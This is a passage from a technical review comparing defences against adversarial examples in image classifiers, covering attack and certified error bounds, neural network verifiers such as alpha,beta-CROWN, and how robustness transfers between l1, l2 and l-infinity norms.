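| Dataset | AT attack bound, 2019 | AT attack bound, 2020 | MMR+AT attack bound, 2019 | MMR+AT attack bound, 2020 | KW certified bound | MMR+AT certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
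| Fashion-MNIST | 21.5 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 27.5 | 32.4 | 30.7 |
| GTS | 29.5 | 31.7 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 36.6 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 48.0 | 54.2 |

AT lost its apparent lead on MNIST when its attack bound rose from 3.0 to 4.7 per cent. This is above the certified bounds of both KW and MMR+AT, so both are now provably better than AT on these images. On CIFAR-10, KW became provably better than MMR+AT. KW's attack bounds did not change on any dataset, and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they could not change because they already equalled the certified bounds.

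The change may not be due to FAB alone, since PGD had also become stronger and the paper reports only the combined result. On Fashion-MNIST and GTS, AT's attack bound is still well below every certified bound, so the order of the defences on those datasets is still unknown.

### Can three images decide a ranking?

In the new MNIST result, KW fails on exactly 44 of 1,000 images and AT on at least 47. This proves that KW leads by at least three images on this sample, but whether it would also lead on handwritten digits in general is a statistical question.

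An error rate of 4.5 per cent, measured on 1,000 images, has a standard error of about 0.66 points, more than twice the 0.3-point gap between KW and AT. This comparison slightly understates the evidence for KW, because both networks were tested on the same images and only those on which exactly one network fails can separate them. The evidence for KW is strongest if AT fails on all 44 of the images that KW fails on, plus three more. Even then, if the two defences were equally good in general, all three extra images would favour the same defence one time in four. If the failures overlap less, the evidence is weaker. A gap of fewer than six images cannot reach the usual 5 per cent level of significance, so a gap of three does not establish that KW is better.

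The true gap may be larger, because 47 counts only the images that the attacks broke, and the verifiers certified none of the others. Tjeng and colleagues provide a separate check on all 10,000 MNIST test images, with other networks of the same design. Their KW network had a robust error of exactly 4.38 per cent. For their adversarially trained network, the error was between 4.21 and 7.21 per cent, because the verifier left 300 images undecided. The KW network has the lower robust error only if at least 18 of those images have adversarial examples.

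KW's lead over AT on CIFAR-10 is better supported. The gap is 45 images, which is about two standard errors if the two networks fail independently. Their failures probably overlap, since an image that is hard for one network tends to be hard for another, and this makes the gap more significant.

KW and MMR+AT differ in provable ℓ∞ robustness by 8 images on MNIST, 17 on Fashion-MNIST, 17 on GTS and 7 on CIFAR-10. By the same calculation, each gap is less than one standard error. Here too, the standard error would be smaller if the networks fail on many of the same images, but the papers don't report how many failures they share. Each defence does better on two of the datasets, and they are best regarded as level under ℓ∞.

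The choice of images also affects the comparison. Under ℓ2 on Fashion-MNIST, KW's attack bound was 18.5 per cent on the full test set in 2019 but 15.9 per cent on the first 1,000 images in 2020, even though Croce and Hein used more attacks. Its certified bound fell from 21.7 to 19.9 per cent, just below AT's new attack bound of 20.6. KW is therefore provably better than AT on the smaller sample, whereas the results on the full test set did not establish which was better. The first 1,000 CIFAR-10 images may also be easier than average. KW's robust error under ℓ∞ was between 46.6 and 48.0 per cent on them, while Tjeng and colleagues found between 49.84 and 50.20 per cent on all 10,000 for a KW network with nearly the same clean error.

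### Verifier, tuning and network size

The verifier may exaggerate KW's lead under ℓ2, because the only one used there relies on the same bound that KW minimises in training. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the result is to be expected. The verifier did not create the lead, however, since the attack bounds do not depend on it and mostly show the same lead. KW's attack bound is lower than MMR's on all four datasets and lower than MMR+AT's on three, with a tie on CIFAR-10.

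Croce and colleagues also did not treat the defences equally. They tuned MMR on each dataset but set KW's training radius to the test radius. They took the KW networks for ℓ∞ on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 from Wong and Kolter's published work and retrained the others with the released code. Both choices would tend to favour MMR, so they could explain some of MMR+AT's wins but not KW's. AT may also have been at a disadvantage because its training batches included unmodified images.

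Each cell in the tables describes one trained network, and neither paper reports how much the figures vary between training runs. One discrepancy suggests that they may vary considerably. For MMR+AT on MNIST under ℓ2, the clean error, attack bound and certified bound are 2.12, 4.6 and 9.7 per cent in the 2019 paper, and 1.73, 3.7 and 12.1 per cent in the 2020 paper. Both papers give clean error on the full test set, so sampling can't explain the difference in that figure, and all their other clean errors for these defences agree to within 0.05 points. Croce and colleagues note that they took this network from epoch 50 instead of 100 because of optimisation problems, so Croce and Hein probably tested a different version. MMR+AT ranks between KW and MMR on certified error with either set of figures.

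Network size may matter more than the choice of defence. Tjeng and colleagues also verified a KW network for MNIST with 48,064 ReLUs, ten times as many as the small CNN. Its robust error at radius 0.1 was between 2.73 and 2.74 per cent, compared with 4.38 per cent for the small CNN. That improvement of more than 1.6 points is larger than the 1.1-point range of the 2020 attack bounds for AT, KW and MMR+AT on MNIST.

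## Is a network without a certificate weak, or only unproved?

When Croce and colleagues tested the adversarially trained CNN on MNIST under ℓ∞, their attacks broke 3.0 per cent of the images, and the verifiers could not prove any of the others safe. Some of those others may have adversarial examples that every attack missed, and the rest are safe but unproved. AT is a weak defence if most of the unbroken images have adversarial examples, but if most are safe, the problem is that the verifiers cannot prove it.

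### One switch per unstable ReLU

A complete verifier can tell these cases apart, given enough time. The one by Tjeng and colleagues writes the network as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some variables may take only whole-number values. An unstable ReLU with input t between ℓ and u and output z gets a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ t, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ t − ℓ(1 − a).

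With a = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ t, so z must equal t, and t cannot be negative. With a = 0, z must be zero, and t cannot be positive. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities would describe the triangle from robust-loss training.

The solver then looks for a permitted image on which a wrong class outscores the correct one, or for a proof that there is none. It first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1. If the resulting linear program doesn't decide the question, the solver picks one switch and solves separate cases with it set to 0 and to 1. With k unstable units there may be 2ᵏ cases, so the worst-case time is exponential in k, but the solver can drop a case as soon as its bound proves that no wrong class can outscore the correct one there.

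Splitting one ReLU into its on and off cases can be enough to prove a point safe when the linear program cannot. An example is the margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at the point (1, 0.5), with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.45. The first unit is always on, but the input to the second ranges from −0.4 to 1.4. The triangle relaxation allows a margin as low as −0.1, so the linear program cannot prove the point safe. If the second unit is on, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.1. If it is off, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6. The margin is positive in both cases, so the point is safe.

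Much of the verifier's speed comes from avoiding switches. It computes each unit's range with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs for a tighter range only if the unit's sign is still undecided. On a KW network for MNIST at radius 0.1, the verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average, almost all of it computing these ranges. The median image needed no branching. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the ranges over all possible images instead of only those in the small ball, the average time rose to 58 seconds and the average number of cases rose from about 2 to 650.

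### Why some networks are harder to prove safe

KW reduces the number of unstable units because they loosen the bound that it minimises, and MMR does so by pushing their hyperplanes away from the training images. The losses in standard training and AT depend only on the class scores for clean or attacked images, so they don't penalise a unit that switches close to an image as long as those scores are correct.

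Adversarial training (AT) makes units more stable as a side effect. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of methods that train networks for certification, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) fed MNIST networks 50 randomly perturbed copies of each image and counted the units that switched on or off. Adversarially trained networks had far fewer of these units than standard ones. A network trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), which bounds each unit separately, had a third as many as one trained with EDAC, a newer form of AT. Sampling can miss units that switch only at rare points, so all these counts are lower bounds.

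Two networks with identical scores can differ in instability, because instability depends on how a network computes its scores. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called Relusplitter that rewrites a network to have more unstable units without changing its outputs.

The effect is easy to reproduce by hand. For the margin ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1 at (1, 0.5), Wong and Kolter's bound at radius 0.4 is about 0.106. The first unit is stable there and outputs t = x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0.7 and 2.3. Now replace it with

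ReLU(t − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − t) + 1.5,

which always equals t. No output in the ball changes, but both new units are unstable, and the bound falls to about −0.294. The certificate is lost although the point is exactly as safe as before.

### How much time MMR saves

Croce and colleagues timed the mixed-integer verifier on MNIST CNNs trained with different MMR weights λ and both target distances set to 0.15. The verifier had 120 seconds for each of 1,000 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

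Without MMR, the verifier took almost 2,000 minutes. With a limit of two minutes for each of the 1,000 images, it must have run out of time on nearly all of them. Croce and colleagues say that it certified 1 per cent of the points, but the certified bound on error was 100 per cent, so "certified" here must mean proved either safe or unsafe. The verifier proved no image safe, and the 1 per cent may be little more than the images that the network misclassifies without an attack. This network was probably weak as well as unproved, because attacks on the standard CNN in the main comparison succeeded for at least 74 per cent of the images.

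With MMR, the same 1,000 images took between 35 and 79 minutes, or about two to five seconds each, and the verifier decided at least 99.3 per cent of them. Even a small λ brought the bounds close together. Verification became faster and decided more images as λ rose to 2, but at λ = 3 the network became less robust and verification slowed again. The experiment did not include an adversarially trained network, so it shows what MMR adds to standard training but not how it compares with AT.

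Xiao and colleagues pursue the same goal more directly, with a loss term that penalises ReLUs whose inputs change sign within the ball. Croce and colleagues compare their results with published ones for the same CNN architecture. All figures are percentages under the ℓ∞ norm.

| Dataset | Training | Clean error | Attack bound | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Xiao and colleagues | 1.32 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
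| MNIST, 0.1 | MMR+AT | 1.19 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Xiao and colleagues | 38.88 | 50.1 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MMR+AT | 35.38 | 47.9 | 54.2 |

On MNIST, MMR+AT's certified bound is below the attack bound of Xiao and colleagues' network. This would prove MMR+AT better if both bounds came from the same images, but Xiao and colleagues used the full test set and Croce and colleagues used the first 1,000 images. The gap of 1.3 points is about two standard errors, so MMR+AT is probably better on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the certified bounds are practically equal. The range between the attack bound and the certified bound is narrower for Xiao and colleagues' network (4.0 points against 6.3), so MMR+AT does not always produce the network that is easier to verify.

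### Branch and bound with cheaper bounds

The verifiers of 2019 were slow partly because a mixed-integer solver has to solve a linear program for every case. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP again in 2026, replaces most of these programs with backward passes like Wong and Kolter's. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give its main components, which work together roughly as follows:

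1. Bound the margin with a backward pass, and improve the slopes for the unstable units by gradient ascent.
2. If the bound is still not positive, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case.
3. Bound the new cases together on a graphics card, drop those that are proved safe, and split the others again.

A single backward pass usually gives a weaker bound than a linear program, but it takes so much less computation that the verifier can check many more cases.

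The β in the name refers to how the verifier uses the information from a split. In the "off" case of the example at radius 0.45, x₁ − x₂ is at most zero. Adding β(x₁ − x₂) with β ≥ 0 therefore never raises the margin, so the minimum of the new expression over the whole ball is still a valid lower bound. The bound is 0.6 with β = 0. With β = 1, the expression becomes 2x₁ and the bound rises to 1.1, the true minimum for that case. The verifier finds good values of β by gradient ascent too.

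α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that every actual solution satisfies but that remove part of the relaxed set. Clip-and-Verify, a step introduced in 2025, discards parts of the search domain that are already proved safe. Its developers report that this cut the running time by more than half on a problem from control theory. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can still use the mixed-integer program, with tighter ranges for the units.

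### Adversarially trained networks under longer and newer searches

Tjeng and colleagues obtained a certified bound of 7.21 per cent for their own adversarially trained MNIST network, which suggests that the 100 per cent in the shared comparison was partly due to the solver's time limit. They allowed the solver 1,200 seconds per image, ten times as long as Croce and colleagues did. The two teams trained their networks separately, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference. But the result shows that a small adversarially trained network can be provably robust.

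For larger networks, the newer verifiers have not closed the gap. Mao and colleagues trained seven-layer convolutional networks with PGD and tested them with AutoAttack and MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier. The table converts their accuracies into percentage errors. The last column gives the lowest certified bound that any method in the benchmark achieved, always with a network trained for certification. TinyImageNet contains photographs from 200 classes.

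| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Clean error, PGD | Attack bound, PGD | Lowest certified bound, any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.57 | 6.17 | 6.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 11.33 | 27.59 | 35.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 21.29 | 64.07 | 64.59 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 53.22 | 66.84 | 72.27 |

Mao and colleagues give the certified accuracy of every PGD network as approximately zero. They base this on only the first ten images, none of which the verifier could certify in the 1,000 seconds it had for each. If 26 per cent of all images were provable within that time, the verifier would still fail on all ten about one time in twenty. The result rules out a high certified accuracy under this verifier but doesn't establish that the figure is close to zero.

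The lack of a certificate also does not show that the networks are weak. On MNIST at radius 0.1, AutoAttack broke hardly any images beyond those the PGD network already misclassified, so most of the others are probably safe and only unproved. This is less clear at large radii, where the PGD attack missed many more adversarial examples on the KW networks. At radius 0.3, a network trained for certification is provably better than the PGD network by 0.12 points, though not better than the one trained with EDAC, whose attack bound is 4.98 per cent.

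The preprint *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) appears to contradict the benchmark, concluding that AT is better than certified training on complex datasets. It reports certifying 94 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for an adversarially trained network, but at a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. At that radius, 82 per cent were also certified for a network with standard training. At 0.008, close to the usual 2/255, the figure for AT is 58 per cent.

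There are stronger reasons to give the preprint little weight. It tests 512 images per radius and reports no clean accuracy. Its definition of a certificate requires the network to classify the image correctly, so certifying 94 per cent of randomly chosen test images would require a clean accuracy of about 94 per cent. Mao and colleagues' convolutional network reached only 91.27 per cent with standard training, while Deshmukh and colleagues used a small, mostly fully connected network. Perhaps they counted only images that the network classified correctly.

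Their MNIST results are even odder. The certified share for the IBP network rises from 18 per cent at radius 0.01 to 78 per cent at 0.08. A certificate for the larger radius also covers the smaller one, so one network's certified share cannot rise with the radius. Their IBP network on CIFAR-10 has no certificates at 0.008, whereas Mao and colleagues certified 55.99 per cent of images for theirs at 2/255 (about 0.0078). Something probably went wrong in the training or the evaluation.

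### What verifiers can now decide

In the 2026 competition, which better reflects the state of the art, α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. It decided all 186 tasks on the aircraft-control networks that Katz and colleagues introduced, within the limit of about two minutes each. In the original work, some of those tasks took days or never finished.

Verification tools can also settle this question for small adversarially trained networks. One set of 1,080 tasks uses text classifiers with 128 hidden units, trained against PGD. Each task is to determine whether the classifier correctly labels every point in a box of 30-dimensional inputs. Two tools decided every task within 20 seconds each, finding 418 boxes safe and a counterexample in the other 662. Most failures to prove safety on these networks therefore reflect real weakness.

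A different set contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from PGD. SuperSimple, a baseline that combines PGD with bounds but does no branching, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, found 45. The organisers marked one of α,β-CROWN's 60 answers as wrong. On the Relusplitter tasks, SuperSimple decided 52 of 120, while α,β-CROWN decided all of them.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but some of the properties allow changes to only a single pixel. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, α,β-CROWN decided 80 per cent of the tasks. Its own developers had proposed these tasks, after removing the images that a simple bound could certify.

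Current verifiers cannot settle every case, even for networks trained for certification. Ladner and colleagues report a test of six such networks on 10,000 images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, in which α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided. For one CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, it certified 66.04 per cent of the images and ran out of time on 6.58 per cent. For a wider version, it certified 60.28 per cent and ran out of time on 14.33 per cent. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent for the first network and between 60.28 and 74.61 per cent for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust despite having fewer certificates.

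## Does protection against one norm carry over to another?

Resistance to attack often carries over from one norm to another, but certificates seldom do, and both transfer worst from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. Most of the evidence comes from Croce and Hein, who attacked and verified the small CNNs under all three norms, including those not used in a network's training.

### Resistance to attack

Each cell gives the attack bounds under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, in per cent, on the first 1,000 test images. The first column lists each training method and its norm.

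| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | GTS | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.3 / 3.1 / 88.5 | 31.3 / 65.8 / 100 | 60.5 / 38.4 / 71.1 | 61.0 / 48.9 / 88.6 |
| AT, ℓ∞ | 1.8 / 1.7 / 4.7 | 19.0 / 17.1 / 25.4 | 64.0 / 24.9 / 31.7 | 39.6 / 33.3 / 52.5 |
| AT, ℓ2 | 2.1 / 2.2 / 25.9 | 15.9 / 20.6 / 98.8 | 44.0 / 27.2 / 58.9 | 41.9 / 35.3 / 62.1 |
| AT, all three | 2.1 / 1.7 / 4.9 | 22.2 / 20.3 / 28.3 | 41.8 / 24.0 / 41.2 | 47.7 / 41.7 / 57.0 |
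| KW, ℓ∞ | 3.6 / 2.8 / 4.4 | 42.7 / 30.5 / 32.4 | 87.8 / 41.1 / 36.1 | 51.9 / 39.9 / 46.6 |
| KW, ℓ2 | 2.4 / 2.3 / 10.3 | 15.8 / 15.9 / 66.7 | 46.5 / 30.8 / 57.0 | 47.3 / 44.6 / 53.6 |

Adversarial training against ℓ∞ also protects against ℓ2. On all four datasets, its ℓ2 attack bound is slightly lower than that of the network trained against ℓ2 itself. Most of these gaps could be noise, but their direction is consistent.

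Training against ℓ2 protects much less well against ℓ∞. On Fashion-MNIST, the ℓ∞ attack bound for adversarial training against ℓ2 is 98.8 per cent, hardly better than for standard training. The radii partly explain this, since shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, more than nine times the ℓ2 radius of 0.3.

Training against ℓ∞ can apparently make a network weaker under ℓ1. On GTS, the lower bound on ℓ1 error found by attacks is 87.8 per cent for KW trained for ℓ∞, compared with 60.5 per cent for standard training. KW's higher clean error accounts for only about a third of the gap. MMR and MMR+AT trained for ℓ∞ are also worse than standard training, at 71.3 and 82.8 per cent, whereas every defence trained for ℓ2 is better. Because these figures are lower bounds, the standard network could be as weak as the KW network, but only if the attacks missed adversarial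 examples for more than a quarter of the images.

Dual norms may explain why training against ℓ∞ attacks can leave a classifier vulnerable to ℓ1 attacks. Suppose one linear classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single pixel value, and another puts a weight of 0.01 on each of 100 values. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 4/255 can lower either classifier's score by about 0.016. An ℓ1 attacker with radius 3 can lower the second score by only 0.03, but the first by as much as 1, the full range of a pixel value. Training against ℓ∞ penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to drive many of them to zero and make the decision depend on fewer pixels. Croce and Hein did not test this explanation.

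### Where the adversarial examples lie

Croce and Hein also checked whether attacks under different norms find the same perturbations. They ran PGD on the standard networks under one norm and counted how many of the resulting adversarial examples also fell within the radius for another. No ℓ∞ example fell within the ℓ1 radius, and no ℓ1 example fell within the ℓ∞ radius on any dataset, even though most of the ℓ1 ball's volume lies inside the ℓ∞ ball. The successful ℓ1 attacks were in the small part of the ℓ1 ball outside the ℓ∞ ball, where a few pixels change a lot.

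By contrast, every ℓ2 example on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST fell within the ℓ∞ radius, so a network that resists ℓ∞ attacks should resist many ℓ2 attacks too. But this overlap can't be the whole explanation, because AT against ℓ∞ also protected against ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and GTS, where only 16 per cent and 0.3 per cent of ℓ2 examples fell within the ℓ∞ radius.

The test covers only the examples that one attack found, and others may exist. In Croce and Hein's main experiments, each step of the ℓ1 attack on MNIST changed only eight pixels, about 1 per cent of the image. Dividing the whole ℓ1 budget of 1 equally among eight pixels changes each by 0.125, which exceeds the ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. If the overlap test used the same setting, its design made the result more likely.

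*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports that ℓ1 attacks on standard networks can be spread more thinly. On a CIFAR-10 network, capping the change to each value reduced the median largest change from 0.306 to 0.063 at about the same ℓ1 size, and raised the median number of values that effectively carried the perturbation from 37 to 90. But 0.063 is still eight times the ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, so this does not show that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ adversarial examples overlap in the shared test bed.

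### Certificates

The next table gives certified bounds under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, in per cent, for the same images and radii.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | GTS | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KW, ℓ∞ | 100 / 100 / 4.4 | 100 / 99.2 / 32.4 | 100 / 77.7 / 36.6 | 100 / 66.1 / 48.0 |
| KW, ℓ2 | 100 / 6.6 / 10.3 | 19.8 / 19.9 / 86.8 | 100 / 35.3 / 63.0 | 100 / 49.3 / 54.7 |
| MMR, ℓ∞ | 100 / 100 / 6.0 | 100 / 100 / 33.6 | 99.6 / 41.7 / 49.6 | 100 / 68.4 / 61.0 |
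| MMR, ℓ2 | 62.3 / 14.3 / 99.9 | 39.4 / 33.2 / 100 | 80.4 / 36.6 / 63.6 | 98.0 / 56.3 / 86.1 |
| MMR+AT, ℓ∞ | 100 / 100 / 3.6 | 100 / 100 / 30.7 | 100 / 44.7 / 38.4 | 100 / 84.7 / 54.2 |
| MMR+AT, ℓ2 | 99.9 / 12.1 / 76.8 | 55.4 / 37.8 / 99.1 | 84.3 / 33.8 / 60.2 | 99.9 / 54.2 / 74.1 |

Attacks and certificates can give very different results, as they do for KW trained for ℓ∞ on MNIST. Its certified bound on error is 4.4 per cent under ℓ∞ but 100 per cent under ℓ1 and ℓ2, although attacks raise the error to only 3.6 per cent under ℓ1 and 2.8 per cent under ℓ2. Even if every ℓ2 example that PGD finds lies within the ℓ∞ radius, a certificate must also cover all other ℓ2 perturbations, including a change of 0.3 to a single pixel.

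The 100 per cent bound applies only at the test radii. A perturbation with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm of at most 0.1 cannot change any pixel by more than 0.1, so every ℓ∞ certificate at radius 0.1 also holds for those norms at that radius. The same network therefore has a certified bound of at most 4.4 per cent at radius 0.1 in both norms, which is a third of the ℓ2 test radius and a tenth of the ℓ1 test radius.

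Part of the gap may come from the verifier. Croce and Hein used the mixed-integer verifier only for ℓ∞, because the preliminary steps that reduce its search work well only for that norm. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 they used Wong and Kolter's bound, which becomes loose when many ReLUs are unstable. Sparse weights could make it looser. The input to a first-layer unit with a single weight of 1 can move in either direction by 0.1 under ℓ∞, 0.3 under ℓ2 and 1 under ℓ1. If the unit instead has 16 weights of 1/16, its input can move by 0.1, 0.075 and 0.0625 respectively. A network with sparse weights can therefore have units that are stable under ℓ∞ but unstable under ℓ1.

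Croce and Hein say that provably robust models for one norm come with no guarantee against others, but their results include clear exceptions. On CIFAR-10, KW trained for ℓ2 has a certified bound of 54.7 per cent under ℓ∞, which is better than the 61.0 per cent for MMR trained for ℓ∞. On Fashion-MNIST, KW trained for ℓ2 has a certified bound of 19.8 per cent under ℓ1, almost the same as under ℓ2. On GTS, MMR trained for ℓ∞ has a certified bound of 41.7 per cent under ℓ2, within a point of its attack bound.

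Provable robustness does not carry over from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. All 12 networks trained for provable ℓ∞ robustness have a certified upper bound on ℓ1 error of at least 99.6 per cent. Transfer from ℓ2 to ℓ1 is erratic. With KW training for ℓ2, most Fashion-MNIST images can be certified under ℓ1 but no MNIST images can, although MNIST is the easier dataset.

Protection against one norm also carries over poorly with newer training methods. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) used CIFAR-10 with radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. A network trained for ℓ∞ certificates had ℓ2 certificates for only 6.0 per cent of images, and one trained for ℓ2 had no ℓ∞ certificates.

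### Training against several norms

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, extended adversarial training by running one attack per norm on every training image. Their maximum strategy trains only on the attacked version of the image with the highest loss, while the average strategy trains on all the attacked versions with equal weight. Under both strategies, the computation grows in proportion to the number of norms.

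They also needed a better ℓ1 attack than ordinary PGD, which makes very slow progress because the steepest ℓ1 step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. Their attack, SLIDE, changes every pixel whose gradient is among the largest few per cent. When they fixed that percentage, the network overfitted to the attack, so they drew the percentage at random between 0.5 and 20.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can resist both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature equals y most of the time, and each of many weak features follows a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η is small. An ℓ1 attack of radius 2 can flip the strong feature's sign, and an ℓ∞ attack of radius 2η can shift every weak feature to the other class's distribution.

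After the ℓ∞ attack, an example of class +1 has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. An example of class −1 looks exactly the same after the ℓ1 attack, but the correct answer is now −1. The other two combinations mirror these, so for any classifier

accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack + accuracy under the ℓ1 attack = 1.

A classifier with 90 per cent accuracy under one attack therefore has 10 per cent under the other. Real images are far more complex, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge, so the size of the trade-off in practice has to be measured by experiment.

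They measured it on 1,000 images per dataset. The radii were larger than in the shared test bed: 10 for ℓ1, 2 for ℓ2 and 0.3 for ℓ∞ on MNIST, and about 7.8 for ℓ1 and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. The table shows their accuracies converted to attack bounds, in per cent. In the union columns, the attacker may choose whichever norm works best on each image.

| Training | MNIST, ℓ1 / ℓ2 / ℓ∞ | MNIST, union | CIFAR-10, ℓ1 / ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, union |
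|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.6 / 91.5 / 100 | 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 |
| AT, ℓ∞ | 87.9 / 88.7 / 8.9 | 93.2 | 83.6 / 29.0 | 83.6 |
| AT, ℓ1 | 21.5 / 49.4 / 100 | 100 | 33.8 / 46.6 | 46.9 |
| AT, ℓ2 | 32.0 / 28.2 / 99.6 | 99.6 | not tested | not tested |
| AT, average | 46.1 / 41.7 / 23.3 | 50.1 | 39.2 / 35.9 | 40.6 |
| AT, maximum | 37.4 / 44.0 / 28.3 | 47.6 | 37.5 / 34.3 | 38.9 |

Without a trade-off, one network could match each specialist in that specialist's norm, and the union figure could be as low as 28.2 per cent on MNIST and 33.8 per cent on CIFAR-10. The maximum strategy came within about five points of this on CIFAR-10 but missed it by 19 points on MNIST.

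Misleading gradients explain part of the MNIST failure. The network trained against ℓ∞ learned to threshold the image, as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues did. Thresholding makes it hard for gradient-based attacks to find useful changes, so PGD broke only 21.9 per cent of the images under ℓ2, while an attack that uses no gradients broke 86.0 per cent. Networks trained against all three norms also learned to threshold, so the attacks used in their training were too weak. Croce and Hein's low ℓ1 attack bounds for AT on MNIST deserve some caution for the same reason, because both of their ℓ1 attacks use gradients, whereas one of their ℓ2 attacks does not.

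An attacker can also mix norms, for example by combining a perturbation of half the ℓ1 radius with one of half the ℓ∞ radius. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, against a linear classifier, mixing gives no advantage to an attacker who can already choose a perturbation from either norm ball. On CIFAR-10, mixing raised the attack bound for the maximum strategy only from 38.9 to 42.0 per cent.

Croce and Hein used the maximum strategy for AT against all three norms. Compared with AT against ℓ∞ alone, it lowered the union attack bound only on GTS, from 64.0 to 45.2 per cent. The bound rose from 26.3 to 29.6 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and from 52.5 to 57.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, and barely changed on MNIST. At these radii ℓ∞ attacks cause most of the errors outside GTS, so training against the other norms could help little. The small CNN may also lack the capacity to resist all three. Its clean error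 on CIFAR-10 rose by more than eight points, compared with less than one for Tramèr and Boneh's much larger network.

### Larger networks

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published networks, most of them far larger than the CNN, with combinations of attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. The table gives attack bounds on CIFAR-10, in per cent, from the strongest combinations. It omits a twelfth ℓ∞-trained network, which failed on every image under all three norms, and two networks trained to resist changes to a limited number of pixels.

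| Networks | ℓ1, radius 12 | ℓ2, radius 0.5 | ℓ∞, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 trained against ℓ∞ | 84.6–95.6 | 29.7–41.7 | 32.1–48.8 |
| 4 trained against ℓ2 | 56.4–72.9 | 22.9–29.6 | 56.0–69.9 |
| 1 trained against ℓ1 | 48.3 | 37.8 | 64.3 |
| 1 trained against all three | 59.7 | 41.1 | 64.0 |

Training against ℓ∞ again protects against ℓ2 but hardly against ℓ1. The clearest comparison is between two networks of the same design from the same research team. The ℓ1 attack bound is 95.6 per cent for the network trained against ℓ∞ and 56.4 per cent for the one trained against ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the bounds are 42.6 and 56.0 per cent respectively, so the network trained against ℓ2 is 13 points worse under ℓ∞ but 39 points better under ℓ1.

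The network trained against all three norms uses MSD, a method from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) that chooses among the norms at every step of the attack. This network does no better overall than the one trained against ℓ1 alone, but the two networks come from different teams, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of the methods.

On ImageNet, transfer varies widely even among networks trained against the same norm. Scionis and colleagues attacked all ten ℓ∞-trained networks with an ℓ1 radius of 40. Five have ℓ1 attack bounds between 59.3 and 68.0 per cent, and the other five between 91.9 and 98.1. Two networks with nearly equal ℓ∞ attack bounds, 53.9 and 54.7 per cent, have ℓ1 bounds of 63.9 and 91.9. Because all of these attacks rely on gradients, some of the apparent resistance could be another case of misleading gradients. If the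 resistance is real, something in the architecture or the training recipe matters as much for transfer as the choice of norm.

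## Can one network be certified against every norm at once?

Croce and Hein trained small networks whose decisions they could certify under the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms together for 79 per cent of MNIST images but only 35 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Their method, MMR-Universal, applies the MMR penalty to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at the same time. It has no ℓ2 term because protection under ℓ2 should follow from protection under the other two.

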